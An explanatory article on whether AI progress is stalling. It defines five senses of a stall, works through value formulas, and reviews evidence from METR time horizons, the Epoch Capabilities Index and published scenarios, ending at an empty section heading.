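# What a stall in AI progress could mean, and why a complete halt in useful improvement is thought very unlikely

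## Where do claims that AI is stalling come from?

Claims that artificial intelligence (AI) has stopped improving, or soon will, have recurred throughout its recent growth. Most concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The claims come from academics, journalists, investors and occasionally people who built the models. Some say that the best systems have stopped gaining ability, as measured by tests, while others say that the systems on offer have stopped becoming more useful for the price. One can stop without the other. A model might gain no ability while its price falls by 90%, so that many more firms can afford it. Or a new model might solve harder mathematics problems than the last one did but be no more useful to an accountant who has no such problems.

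### How developers make and improve a model

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. Deep learning sets these values in networks with many layers by repeatedly correcting them on examples. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer feeds the network enormous quantities of text and adjusts the parameters until the network predicts the next word well. The resulting model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it is not yet a very useful assistant.

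*No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, a commentary on the debate of late 2024 by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes how developers train a model further after pretraining. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for good results, to turn the raw predictor into something helpful and to repair gaps that pretraining leaves. For instance, ordinary text contains few good examples of reasoning and planning, so a model trained only on text is prone to errors in both. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so the model can be rewarded without a human judge.

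Running a finished model also takes computing power, called inference compute, and developers can adjust how much it uses. With more of it, the model can write out long intermediate steps, catch a mistake and try another path before it answers. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in a 2024 talk that letting a poker program spend 20 seconds on a hand improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is a narrow case, but models generally reach more correct answers when they work longer, and developers can use those answers in the next round of reinforcement learning.

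Scaling means improving models by using more data, parameters and computing power. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as these inputs grow. For computing power the curve has roughly the form L = a·C^(−b), where L is the error, C is the computing power used in training, and a and b are constants estimated from experiments. If b is 0.05, for example, using ten times as much computing power cuts the error by about 11 percent, and cutting it by another 11 percent requires ten times as much again. The scaling law therefore implies diminishing returns, so observing them does not show that the law has failed. The formula also does not specify how far a given fall in error leads to new abilities.

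Researchers measure a model's capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Capability is what a model can do when tested, regardless of its cost or whether anyone uses it. Usefulness is the net gain a user can get from available systems on paid work, after accounting for quality, reliability, price and the work of checking the output. Realised value is the total gain that people and firms actually get, which depends on usefulness and on how widely AI is used.

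Suppose a model drafts in one minute a contract that would take a lawyer an hour, but the lawyer then needs 50 minutes to check it. The capability is impressive, but the usefulness is only the value of the nine minutes saved, minus the price of the model. If one law firm in a hundred uses it, the realised value is small. If a new version makes fewer careless errors and checking takes ten minutes, the time saved rises to 49 minutes, though the model's score on a test of contract drafting may have barely changed.

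### The claims since 2022

Most later claims repeat a phrase from *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an article in the science magazine Nautilus by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning. His central claim was more guarded than the title. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning", and that diminishing returns were perhaps near.

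Marcus cited tests by DeepMind and others of models larger than GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model. In these tests, extra size had begun to help less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. A Google paper had found that bigger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy. Marcus also objected that Kaplan's curves measured how well models predicted words, which he did not accept as a measure of comprehension. He added that the curves were observations that might stop holding, much as Moore's law, the long trend in chip production, had arguably slowed.

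Much of the essay was about whether anyone could rely on these systems. Marcus and a colleague had given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and in the model's continuation the person drinks it and dies. Marcus also noted that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, yet six years later the technology had not replaced a single one. These examples are good evidence that usefulness and realised value were lagging behind the promises, but they are very little evidence about whether the next model would be better than the last.

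OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a year after the essay. It was much better than GPT-3, and people judged later releases against that jump. The essay was therefore badly timed as a warning that scaling would soon stop producing gains. Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that it "was about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for a system that matches people across most mental work. His description is fair to part of the essay, where he argued that trustworthy AI would need hybrids of neural networks and older, rule-based programs. But he also claimed that scaling was already bringing diminishing returns. He has a better case on the narrower point of errors in reasoning, which size alone did not cure and which developers have had to work on through later training.

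The claims of November 2024 were harder to dismiss because they came from inside the industry. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the most influential believers in scaling, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Reuters also cited three unnamed sources who said that leading laboratories had faced delays and disappointing results in trying to outdo GPT-4. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, improved on its predecessors by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might be no better at programming. Employees and researchers blamed a shortage of good new text. Text generated by other models, called synthetic data, was no easy substitute because it made the new model resemble the old ones.

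None of this was published data. Sutskever had also left to co-found a company with much less money than its rivals, and such a company benefits if people believe that spending more on pretraining no longer gives an advantage. Even so, the reports were consistent and, as the Centre for Future Generations noted, extended to Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They described an input wall, meaning that one way of improving models no longer worked as well as it had, while others might still work. Sutskever made the same point, saying that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever". Commentators nevertheless took the news as proof that deep learning as a whole had hit a wall. The Centre compared this to judging the car industry by the combustion engine, whose environmental gains had slowed just as hybrids and electric cars were entering the market.

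A second route to improvement was already open. Two months before the Reuters story, OpenAI had released o1, a model that uses extra computing power to reason before it answers, and other American laboratories followed within months. *What's next for AI?*, an article by IBM, which sells AI itself, quotes Seyed Emadi, who teaches operations at the University of North Carolina, as saying that in 2025 "we stopped making models bigger and started making them wiser." This route also has diminishing returns. In the chart that OpenAI published with o1, each equal gain in score required multiplying the computing power.

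The narrower claim about pretraining has held up reasonably well. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, found that synthetic data was still not replacing real data in pretraining. Reported parameter counts had also stayed near one trillion for three years, although the leading laboratories no longer disclose theirs. Training compute, which outsiders can estimate, kept rising, so developers were still scaling, though possibly in different ways.

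Landymore, in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, describes OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 as disappointing, with only marginal benchmark gains over the previous model and many users finding the new one worse to talk to. The small benchmark gains are evidence about capability, but they cover only one company and one release. The improvement also looks larger when measured from GPT-4, because OpenAI had released several models in between, including o1, that had already given users much of it. The users' complaint was about the model's manner, and a model can become less pleasant to talk to while becoming more capable.

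Google's Gemini 3 models restored some confidence in the technology in November 2025, and for a while people doubted OpenAI's ability to lead instead. Stanford HAI reported rapid improvement in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics over 2025 as a whole, though it acknowledged growing questions about the reliability of benchmarks. Still, the people who were disappointed had a point about expectations. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks a stall is unlikely, told the Guardian that many of the investors putting trillions into AI expect advances to continue at the current pace. If he is right about those investors, a slowdown could cause a financial crash even while the models kept improving.

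The most recent claim comes from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years and published its third report on 10 November 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the panel's twelve takeaways. The first is that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but "is running into data and compute constraints", which is shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference compute. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, explains that new, high-quality data is running short and that the computing power for the most capable models costs too much. Constantin adds that the panel expects developers to depend more on better algorithms, models of modest size and letting a model reason for longer.

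The panel did not report a stall, although a hurried reader could infer one from the headline of Constantin's article, which has scaling "running out of road". In its last takeaway, the panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and adds that the next five should surprise us just as much if the pace is sustained, though it does not promise that it will be. The panel again describes an input wall and forecasts what developers will do about it.

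The same report makes a second claim that is easily confused with the first. The panel writes that "AI is not yet paying its way" because its economic impact does not show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. This claim is about realised value, and it could be true even if models improved every month. These measures also capture little of the benefit to consumers, because most of the tools are free or nearly free. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year in benefit beyond what they paid for generative AI, up from $112 billion a year earlier.

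The AI100 panel's view of scaling is also consistent with the first finding in Stanford HAI's AI Index, "AI capability is not plateauing." The same institute can hold both views because a method can be under strain while its products are still getting better. Part of the index's evidence for this finding is weak, though. It cites a rise from 60 percent to near 100 percent in one year on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, but OpenAI's audit of that benchmark, published in February 2026, had found faulty test cases and signs that models had seen some of the problems in training. It is too early to say what will follow from the panel's diagnosis.

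### How much the failed predictions count for

Claims that AI is hitting a wall go back a long way, though this history doesn't show that such claims are always wrong. Marcus had already written in *Deep Learning*, a paper that preceded the Nautilus essay, that the technique "may well be approaching a wall", and he traced his expectation to 2012. People who weren't declared critics also underestimated progress. SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*, a Vietnamese news report, says that AI100's 2021 panel expected common-sense reasoning to remain difficult for AI. Large language models upset that expectation. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), which announces a talk by the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, lists among the talk's topics why insiders in the field underestimated how far scaling would go.

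A run of failed predictions that AI would stall is weak evidence that the next one will fail. If progress does stop one day, every prediction that it would stop sooner will have been wrong. Forecasts of the end of Moore's law, for example, were wrong for decades before the trend began to slow.

A few years without a stall are only weak evidence that stalls are unlikely. If one person puts the chance of a stall in any year at 20 percent and another puts it at 5 percent, four years without a stall have a probability of about 41 percent on the first view and 81 percent on the second. Those four years should therefore shift an observer's odds toward the second view by a factor of about two, but an observer who began with good reasons for the first view could reasonably keep it.

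The record of skeptics and optimists is also less one-sided than it looks. The late-2024 reports were largely right about pretraining, and commentators erred only in applying them to AI as a whole. Optimists have been wrong too, as Hinton was about radiologists. Someone who disputes the next stall claim therefore needs to say which source of improvement will keep producing gains, or what will replace it, as reinforcement learning and inference compute did when gains from pretraining began to shrink.

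## What exactly would count as a stall?

Anyone who claims that AI has stalled needs to specify what has stopped growing, for how long, and in which systems. Without these details, nobody can check the claim, and two people arguing about a stall may not actually disagree. People use "stall" to mean at least five different claims, which range roughly from the mildest to the boldest, though the last concerns the economy more than the technology.

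### Five claims

A slowdown means that gains continue at a lower rate than before. To show one, an observer needs a measure of capability, an earlier period for comparison, and at least a year of later data, since a few months without progress may only be a gap between releases. The observer must also say whether the claim covers one company or the best public models from any company. This definition doesn't set how much lower the rate must be. Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, has a market called *By EOY 2026, will it seem as if deep learning hit a wall* (EOY means end of year). There, "hit a wall" means only that capabilities are advancing much more slowly than in 2021–2023. One trader objected that a technology that keeps steadily improving has not hit a wall. Another replied that steady but slower improvement fits the market's definition, but agreed that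 most people use the phrase differently.

Even a numerical definition of a slowdown can leave room for dispute. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, estimates their time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Manifold question *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time* asks whether the 50 percent time horizon will grow that slowly over a period of at least four months before 2026. Traders drew opposite conclusions from the same data. One compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with o3, an OpenAI model released less than four months earlier, and calculated a doubling time of 6.5 months. Another compared GPT-5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released within the previous six months, and found that the time horizon had more than doubled. The question's creator then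 chose a rule that looks back six months, and apologised for not specifying the mathematics at the start.

An input wall means that one way of improving models, such as training on more text, stops producing worthwhile gains. The best evidence would come from developers who increase one input, hold the rest roughly constant, and see clearly smaller gains than they expected from earlier results. This should happen at several companies and over at least two generations of models, because a single model can also disappoint due to bad data or mistakes in training. Outsiders can rarely check this, which is why the late-2024 reports about pretraining relied heavily on unnamed sources.

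Some sceptics do not go even this far. *A Bear Case*, a forecast written around the release of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, doubts that any known route to better models is sufficient for AGI, but falling short of AGI is not a stall in any of the five senses. The forecast expects continued progress and declines to say that pretraining will plateau "as such".

In a capability plateau, the best models show no measurable gain on broad tests over a stated period, which should be at least about a year. The tests must also leave room for a gain to appear. Manifold's *Will the highest-scoring LLM on Dec 31, 2026 show <10% improvement* uses the average score on five established benchmarks and counts a gain of under 10 percent as a yes. But if the leading model of 2025 averaged 91 percent, a 10 percent improvement would require a score above 100. The rules replace a benchmark once scores on it pass 98 percent,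 but until then the result would be a stall regardless of what the models can do. A trader who bet on yes gave the reason as benchmark saturation, which occurs when the best models score so high on a test that it no longer distinguishes between them.

The problem extends beyond old benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are improving rapidly on METR's own evaluations, and that this improvement is getting harder to measure. A claim that progress has plateaued therefore needs tests that the best models still often fail and that skilled people can pass. Otherwise, the lack of measurable gain may be due to the test's limits rather than a stall in progress.

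What counts as a stall also depends on whether the claim covers only public models or also those that developers keep for internal use, sometimes for months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI), Mowshowitz discusses METR's investigation of Anthropic. He writes that one could argue from public models alone that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump, but that the unreleased models point to acceleration. A developer could also create an apparent plateau by holding models back. For this reason, Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* does not count a month without new releases as a pause in capabilities unless the leading companies have agreed to one. A claim about public models is easier to test, but a plateau in the technology itself would have to include internal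 models too.

A complete halt, the strongest of the claims about the technology, means that available systems stop becoming more useful in any economically significant way over a stated period. The same jobs, done to the same standard with the best available system, would cost about as much at the end of the period as at the start, including the cost of people checking the work and redoing failures, and no new kinds of job would have become worth giving to AI. "Available" covers every system a customer can get, including old models, small models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If every leading developer failed to improve its best model but a smaller company offered the same quality at half the price, there would be no complete halt.

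The last of the five claims is that realised value stops growing. Testing it would require several years of surveys, company accounts and economic statistics covering all the AI in use, because a recession can hold down almost any measure of value for a year or two. Realised value can stop growing even while the systems get better every month, so a stall of this kind would not mean that AI has no more value to add to the economy.

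### How to calculate the value of AI

A simple identity shows why. Realised value is the sum, over all kinds of task, of the number of tasks, the share done with AI, and the saving on each task done that way:

V = Σ nᵢ · sᵢ · (hᵢ − cᵢ)

For each kind of task i, n is the number of tasks that people want done in a year, s is the share done with AI, h is the cost of having a person do one task without AI, and c is the expected cost of doing it with AI. The last term includes human work:

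cᵢ = aᵢ + kᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) · rᵢ

Here a is the price of running the AI, k is the cost of instructing it and checking its output, p is the chance that the output is acceptable, and r is the cost of redoing a failed task. The formula assumes that checking catches every failure. If it does not, c should also include the expected damage from missed errors.

The saving, h − c, reflects usefulness, and the share s reflects diffusion, which is the spread of a technology through firms and households, along with the changes in work that it requires. The number of tasks reflects neither, because it depends on demand for the work, which can grow when the work gets cheaper or shrink in a recession.

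Success rates can greatly affect this calculation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that, among the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share its AI agents completed on their own rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. Suppose one such task takes a person three hours at $100 an hour, running the agent costs $20, checking its work costs $50, and a failure means doing the whole task by hand. At 23 percent, the expected cost with AI is 20 + 50 + 0.77 × 300, or $301, so the agent saves nothing. At 46 percent, the expected cost falls to $232 and the agent saves $68.

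Those prices are invented, and $20 may be too low. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October. In the example, a price of $88 per task would cancel the gain from the higher success rate, so a capability figure alone is not enough to judge whether a system is worth using.

People can also keep using a tool that slows them down. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers, working on code they knew well, took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. If more people had used those tools in that way, realised value would have fallen as usage rose, so usage figures alone cannot measure value.

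AI does some work that nobody would have paid a person to do. In OpenAI research that The National also cites, 75 percent of surveyed workers said AI let them do tasks they previously could not. For such tasks the human cost overstates the gain, so h should be the most that the user would pay. If a shopkeeper gets a translation for $5 that would have cost $500 from a person, but would never have paid more than $40 for it, the gain is $35.

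### Why one stall does not imply another

Of the five claims, only the claim of a plateau implies a milder one, that progress has slowed. If capability was rising and then plateaus, it has slowed down on the same measure, since a rate of zero is lower than any positive rate. The other claims also seem to run from mild to bold, but someone can accept a bolder one without accepting the milder ones, and evidence for a milder one is not necessarily evidence for the next.

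An input wall doesn't necessarily slow progress. When gains from pretraining weakened in 2024, developers could turn to reinforcement learning and inference compute. Progress can also slow without an input wall. In Open Frontier, a scenario in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), progress slows after 2028 because geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and limits access to computing power. More computing power might still improve the models as much as before, but developers cannot get it.

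A capability plateau does not imply a complete halt, because a fixed model can become cheaper and easier to work with. If the research agent's success rate stays at 46 percent, but the price of running it falls from $20 to $2 and better tools cut the cost of checking from $50 to $25, the saving per task rises from $68 to $111, even though the model's benchmark score would be unchanged.

Usefulness can also stand still while capability rises, for example if new models solve valuable problems only at a higher price than a person charges. There is some evidence that test scores and performance on real work can diverge. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts built on METR's time horizons greatly overstate the length of research task that AI can handle inside OpenAI and Google, and he thinks the gap is widening. But models' success rates on OpenAI's own work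 also rose over those months, so his comparison is evidence of slower gains in usefulness, not of a halt.

The value people get from AI could keep growing after a complete halt, because the share of work done with it, s, can rise while the saving on each task stays the same. The National, citing the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis, reports that generative AI accounted for only 5.7 percent of working hours in August 2025. If that share doubled with the same average saving per hour, the total gain would double. The actual increase would probably be somewhat smaller, because people tend to start with the tasks a tool does best.

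Realised value can also fall while the technology improves. Suppose better technology makes each use of AI 20 percent more valuable, but a deep recession cuts the number of tasks people want done by 30 percent. Realised value then falls by 16 percent (0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84). A public backlash could also lower it by reducing s. The Government Office for Science assumes that more capable systems will generally lead to more adoption, but accepts that legal, cultural or organisational barriers could keep adoption low even if capability is high.

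Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?* concerns a sustained downturn in AI investment, valuations or share prices, such as a fall of at least 30 percent at three major companies that lasts three months. Investors could cause such a downturn just by deciding that they had paid too much. It might slow later research, but it is not in itself evidence about what the models can do.

### What published scenarios mean by a stall

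Several organisations have published scenarios whose names suggest a stall. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, describes a scenario called Progress Stalls. *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a German outlook from the appliedAI Institute updated in August 2026, and *The future of AI*, a study by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), both include a scenario called Plateau. The British government's nearest equivalent is Slow Burn.

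| Scenario | The best models | Period | What still improves | Closest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues: Progress Stalls | Largely the same as in 2025 | Soon after 2025 to 2030 | Ease of use, applications, adoption | Capability plateau |
| appliedAI Institute: Plateau | Only marginally better than now | 36 months | Reliability, speed, cost, integration | Capability plateau or severe slowdown |
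| CFG: Plateau | Near a ceiling, with modest gains | From 2026 to 2027 or 2029, depending on the ending | Size, price, use on phones and laptops | Capability plateau |
| Government Office for Science: Slow Burn | Substantially better than in 2026 | Slower progress after 2028 | Most capabilities, at a lower rate | Slowdown |

None of these scenarios is a complete halt in useful improvement, so they don't support the view that it may end. The appliedAI Institute says that a plateau in capability "does not mean a plateau in impact", and CFG expects AI to become less spectacular but more useful.

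Even the OECD paper's stall scenario, Progress Stalls, leaves room for progress. The paper uses nine indicators of capability, such as language, problem solving and vision, each on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. In Progress Stalls, all nine remain near their present levels of 2 or 3. But the levels are so broad that a model could improve a good deal without reaching the next one. In Progress Slows, the paper's separate scenario for a slowdown, only four of the nine rise by a full level.

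Hobbs and colleagues also give illustrative figures for the length of task that AI could complete half the time, assuming that the best systems level off at double their 2025 task length. For software, this gives four hours, which AI had already passed by February 2026, according to METR's measurements. Capabilities in this scenario therefore count as "largely unchanged" even if task length doubles. Many firms would pay for the further gains in two of the paper's variants. In one, AI gets better at narrow work such as programming and mathematics, and in the other, simple agents do routine computer tasks with acceptable reliability.

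The OECD paper lists many possible causes of its stall. Larger models or more training in reasoning might stop producing gains, or developers might run out of data or computing power. They might also fail to find another innovation as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The cause could equally be a collapse of investment, public caution, or government policy that stops development intentionally or by accident. Most of these causes also appear under Progress Slows, where they are weaker or developers partly overcome them, so finding one of them at work does not tell us which stall to expect. Hobbs and colleagues note that some new algorithms are likely by 2030, and that scaling would probably still bring at least incremental improvement even if its returns were disappointing. They draw a comparison with passenger aircraft, which stopped getting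 much faster after about 1960.

A stall's length matters as much as its depth. CFG's scenario has two endings. In the one that is worse for developers, a huge training run in 2027 brings only modest gains, and the plateau continues. In the other, the same run succeeds, and the plateau ends after little more than a year. An observer in early 2027 could not tell which ending was under way.

The appliedAI Institute sets a clear time period for its three projections (Plateau, Continued Pace and Accelerated Pace), but the boundaries between them are loose. It is hard to say which would apply if progress fell to half its recent rate, although the institute describes the three as covering every possibility. The gains would be more than marginal, unlike in a Plateau, but the recent pace would not have continued.

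Slow Burn has the most misleading name of the four scenarios. By 2030 its AI systems write nearly all code and outperform experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. The scenario has the lowest capability score on the government's scale, but the Government Office for Science explains that even this score means systems substantially more capable than today's. The economic benefit stays small, largely because organisations give AI limited access and autonomy. In Open Frontier, capability is just as low, but adoption, economic gains and the number of workers displaced are all higher. In terms of the identity, much of the difference between the two scenarios is in s.

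Prediction markets also use the same name for different events. In Manifold's *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?*, a winter must be global and requires both deliberate action and an apparent pause in capability gains of at least 12 months. In Manifold's *Contingent on AI being perceived as a threat, will humans deliberately cause an AI winter*, development only has to slow significantly. A trader who reused a forecast from the first question for the second would be treating the odds of a pause as the odds of a slowdown.

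The 2021–2023 wall question is better on this point because it excludes economic impacts, which its creator notes "may still be accelerating". Manifold's *AI Progress Trajectory from 2028 to 2033* instead combines benchmark scores with company revenue and valuations, employment and economic growth. If benchmark scores soared while the economy grew at its usual 3 percent or so, people could reasonably call progress either exponential or linear, and most of their disagreement would be about wording.

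### How small an improvement still counts

Whether AI progress has completely halted depends on how large an improvement has to be to count. If any improvement counts, the claim of a complete halt is trivially false, because over any period worth discussing some developer will fix a bug or some provider will cut a price by 1 percent. We would learn nothing about the future of AI from that. If only a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 counts, a critic could announce a complete halt in most years. Either side can win the argument by moving the threshold, so they need to agree on the size of the improvement and the length of the period before they look at the data.

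One workable test starts with a broad basket of paid tasks and holds the number of tasks, human wages and the required quality at their starting levels. For each kind of task, the tester finds the cheapest acceptable way of doing it, either with a person alone or with the best AI system that ordinary customers can buy. The total potential saving at time t is then:

Uₜ = Σ nᵢ · max(0, hᵢ − cᵢₜ)

The symbols are the same as before, and "max" means that a task adds nothing if AI would cost more than a person. The share s does not appear because U measures what users could save, however few of them do. A complete halt occurs if U, adjusted for inflation, grows by less than 5 percent in total over three years. Suppose doing the whole basket by hand costs $100 million and the best use of AI today would save $20 million. A complete halt would mean that the potential saving is below $21 million three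 years later. A rise to $23 million would be disappointing by recent standards, but not a halt.

Both numbers are judgement calls. Growth of 5 percent over three years is about 1.6 percent a year, too little to give most firms a reason to revise their plans. Three years is long enough to include several rounds of new models, and it matches the appliedAI Institute's horizon. A twelve-month slowdown could too easily be confused with a gap between releases, while waiting ten years would delay the answer until few people needed it. Someone who prefers a threshold of 10 percent and a period of two years can use the same test if they say so in advance.

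The basket should include work that people want done but cannot currently afford, with h set at the most they would pay, because otherwise the test would miss new uses. Testers should also record what it costs to run the systems. A developer may sell at a loss to win customers and raise its prices later, which would make U rise and then fall without any change in the technology.

Even with a 5 percent allowance, a complete halt is a very strong claim, because it has to hold across the whole basket. Suppose programming accounts for $4 million of the $20 million saving. If AI became 25 percent more valuable to programmers and no more valuable to anyone else, the total would reach $21 million and the claim would fail.

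## Has measured capability stopped rising, and would we notice?

The two best-known measures of overall AI capability, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, were both still rising in November 2026. The first measures capability by the length of the tasks models can complete, and the second combines many benchmarks into one score. Neither shows a clear slowdown in the past year, but both are imprecise for the best models, so a plateau that began recently might not have shown up yet.

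### How METR turns test results into hours

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the measure works. METR has more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it pays skilled people to attempt most of them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates. Each model then attempts each task six times, with tools for writing and running code, and a program scores the results.

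For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. In a simple form, the curve is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and β describes how quickly the chance of success, p, falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 0.5. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80 percent time horizon, h × 4^(−1/β).

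The two horizons can be very far apart. METR's first estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 hours and 30 minutes at 50 percent and 1 hour and 3 minutes at 80 percent, which implies a β of about 0.53. METR corrected a mistake in its method in March, and the 50 percent estimate fell to about 12 hours. The 50 percent estimate is therefore of little use to a firm that needs a tool to work four times out of five.

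The time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long a model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete. A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed at about half of two-hour tasks, but its chances vary from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a freelancer could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

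| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours | 2 to 20 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

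METR made all these estimates. *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* (Huckins, 2026) gives the range for Opus 4.5, and *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives the range for Opus 4.6 and the rounded values for the older models.

From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon grew tenfold in 21 months, doubling about every six months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, it grew 18-fold in 14 months, doubling about every three and a half months. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. Most later estimates are around four months.

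The speed-up could be even larger than these figures suggest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of its length. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steeply. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the growth between GPT-4 and o1 was within the easier 2-to-30-minute range, and all later growth has been beyond it.

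The newest points, however, are the least certain. Opus 4.6 scored twice as high as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. But Timothy B. Lee points out that it solved some of METR's hardest problems, leaving METR little basis for an upper limit on its score. He concluded that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that task set.

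METR responded on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that calls for judgement than at programming. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results come from a single point in time, so they don't show whether models' judgement is improving slowly, quickly or not at all.

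### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests

A single benchmark is usually saturated within a year or two. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* links many benchmarks so that the series can continue when one of them wears out. Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on AI. Its method gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a steepness α, and looks for the values that best fit all the known scores at once:

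expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Models that have taken both an older, easier test and a newer, harder one connect the two, so the index can compare models that share no tests. The units are arbitrary, and only differences between scores are meaningful.

The formula also shows why a benchmark stops being useful. On a test with a steepness of 0.2, a model whose capability is 7 points below the test's difficulty should score about 20 percent. A successor that is 14 points better should score about 80 percent. Another 14-point gain would raise the score only to 98.5 percent, and a third would add little more than one percentage point. The models improve by the same amount each time, but anyone who watches only this test will see a plateau.

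Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that progress on the index accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, and that progress on METR's time horizons accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024.

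OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. A gain of 8 points within three months would be more than half of the trend's yearly gain. The size of that jump is not very reliable, because Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models and tests, which can shift older scores by a few points. Still, with a record set in November, any plateau would have to be very recent.

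An overall score can also hide differences between fields. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics tests but 164 on its software tests, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Progress in one field could stop for a time while gains elsewhere kept the overall score rising.

Developers keep similar indexes that include models they have not released. OpenAI's version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. METR found a larger change in Anthropic's version, where scores have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

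The Anthropic result has some important weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Outsiders cannot check the factor of 1.9, though it would have to be very wrong to be consistent with a plateau.

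### Two hard tests that models mastered within months

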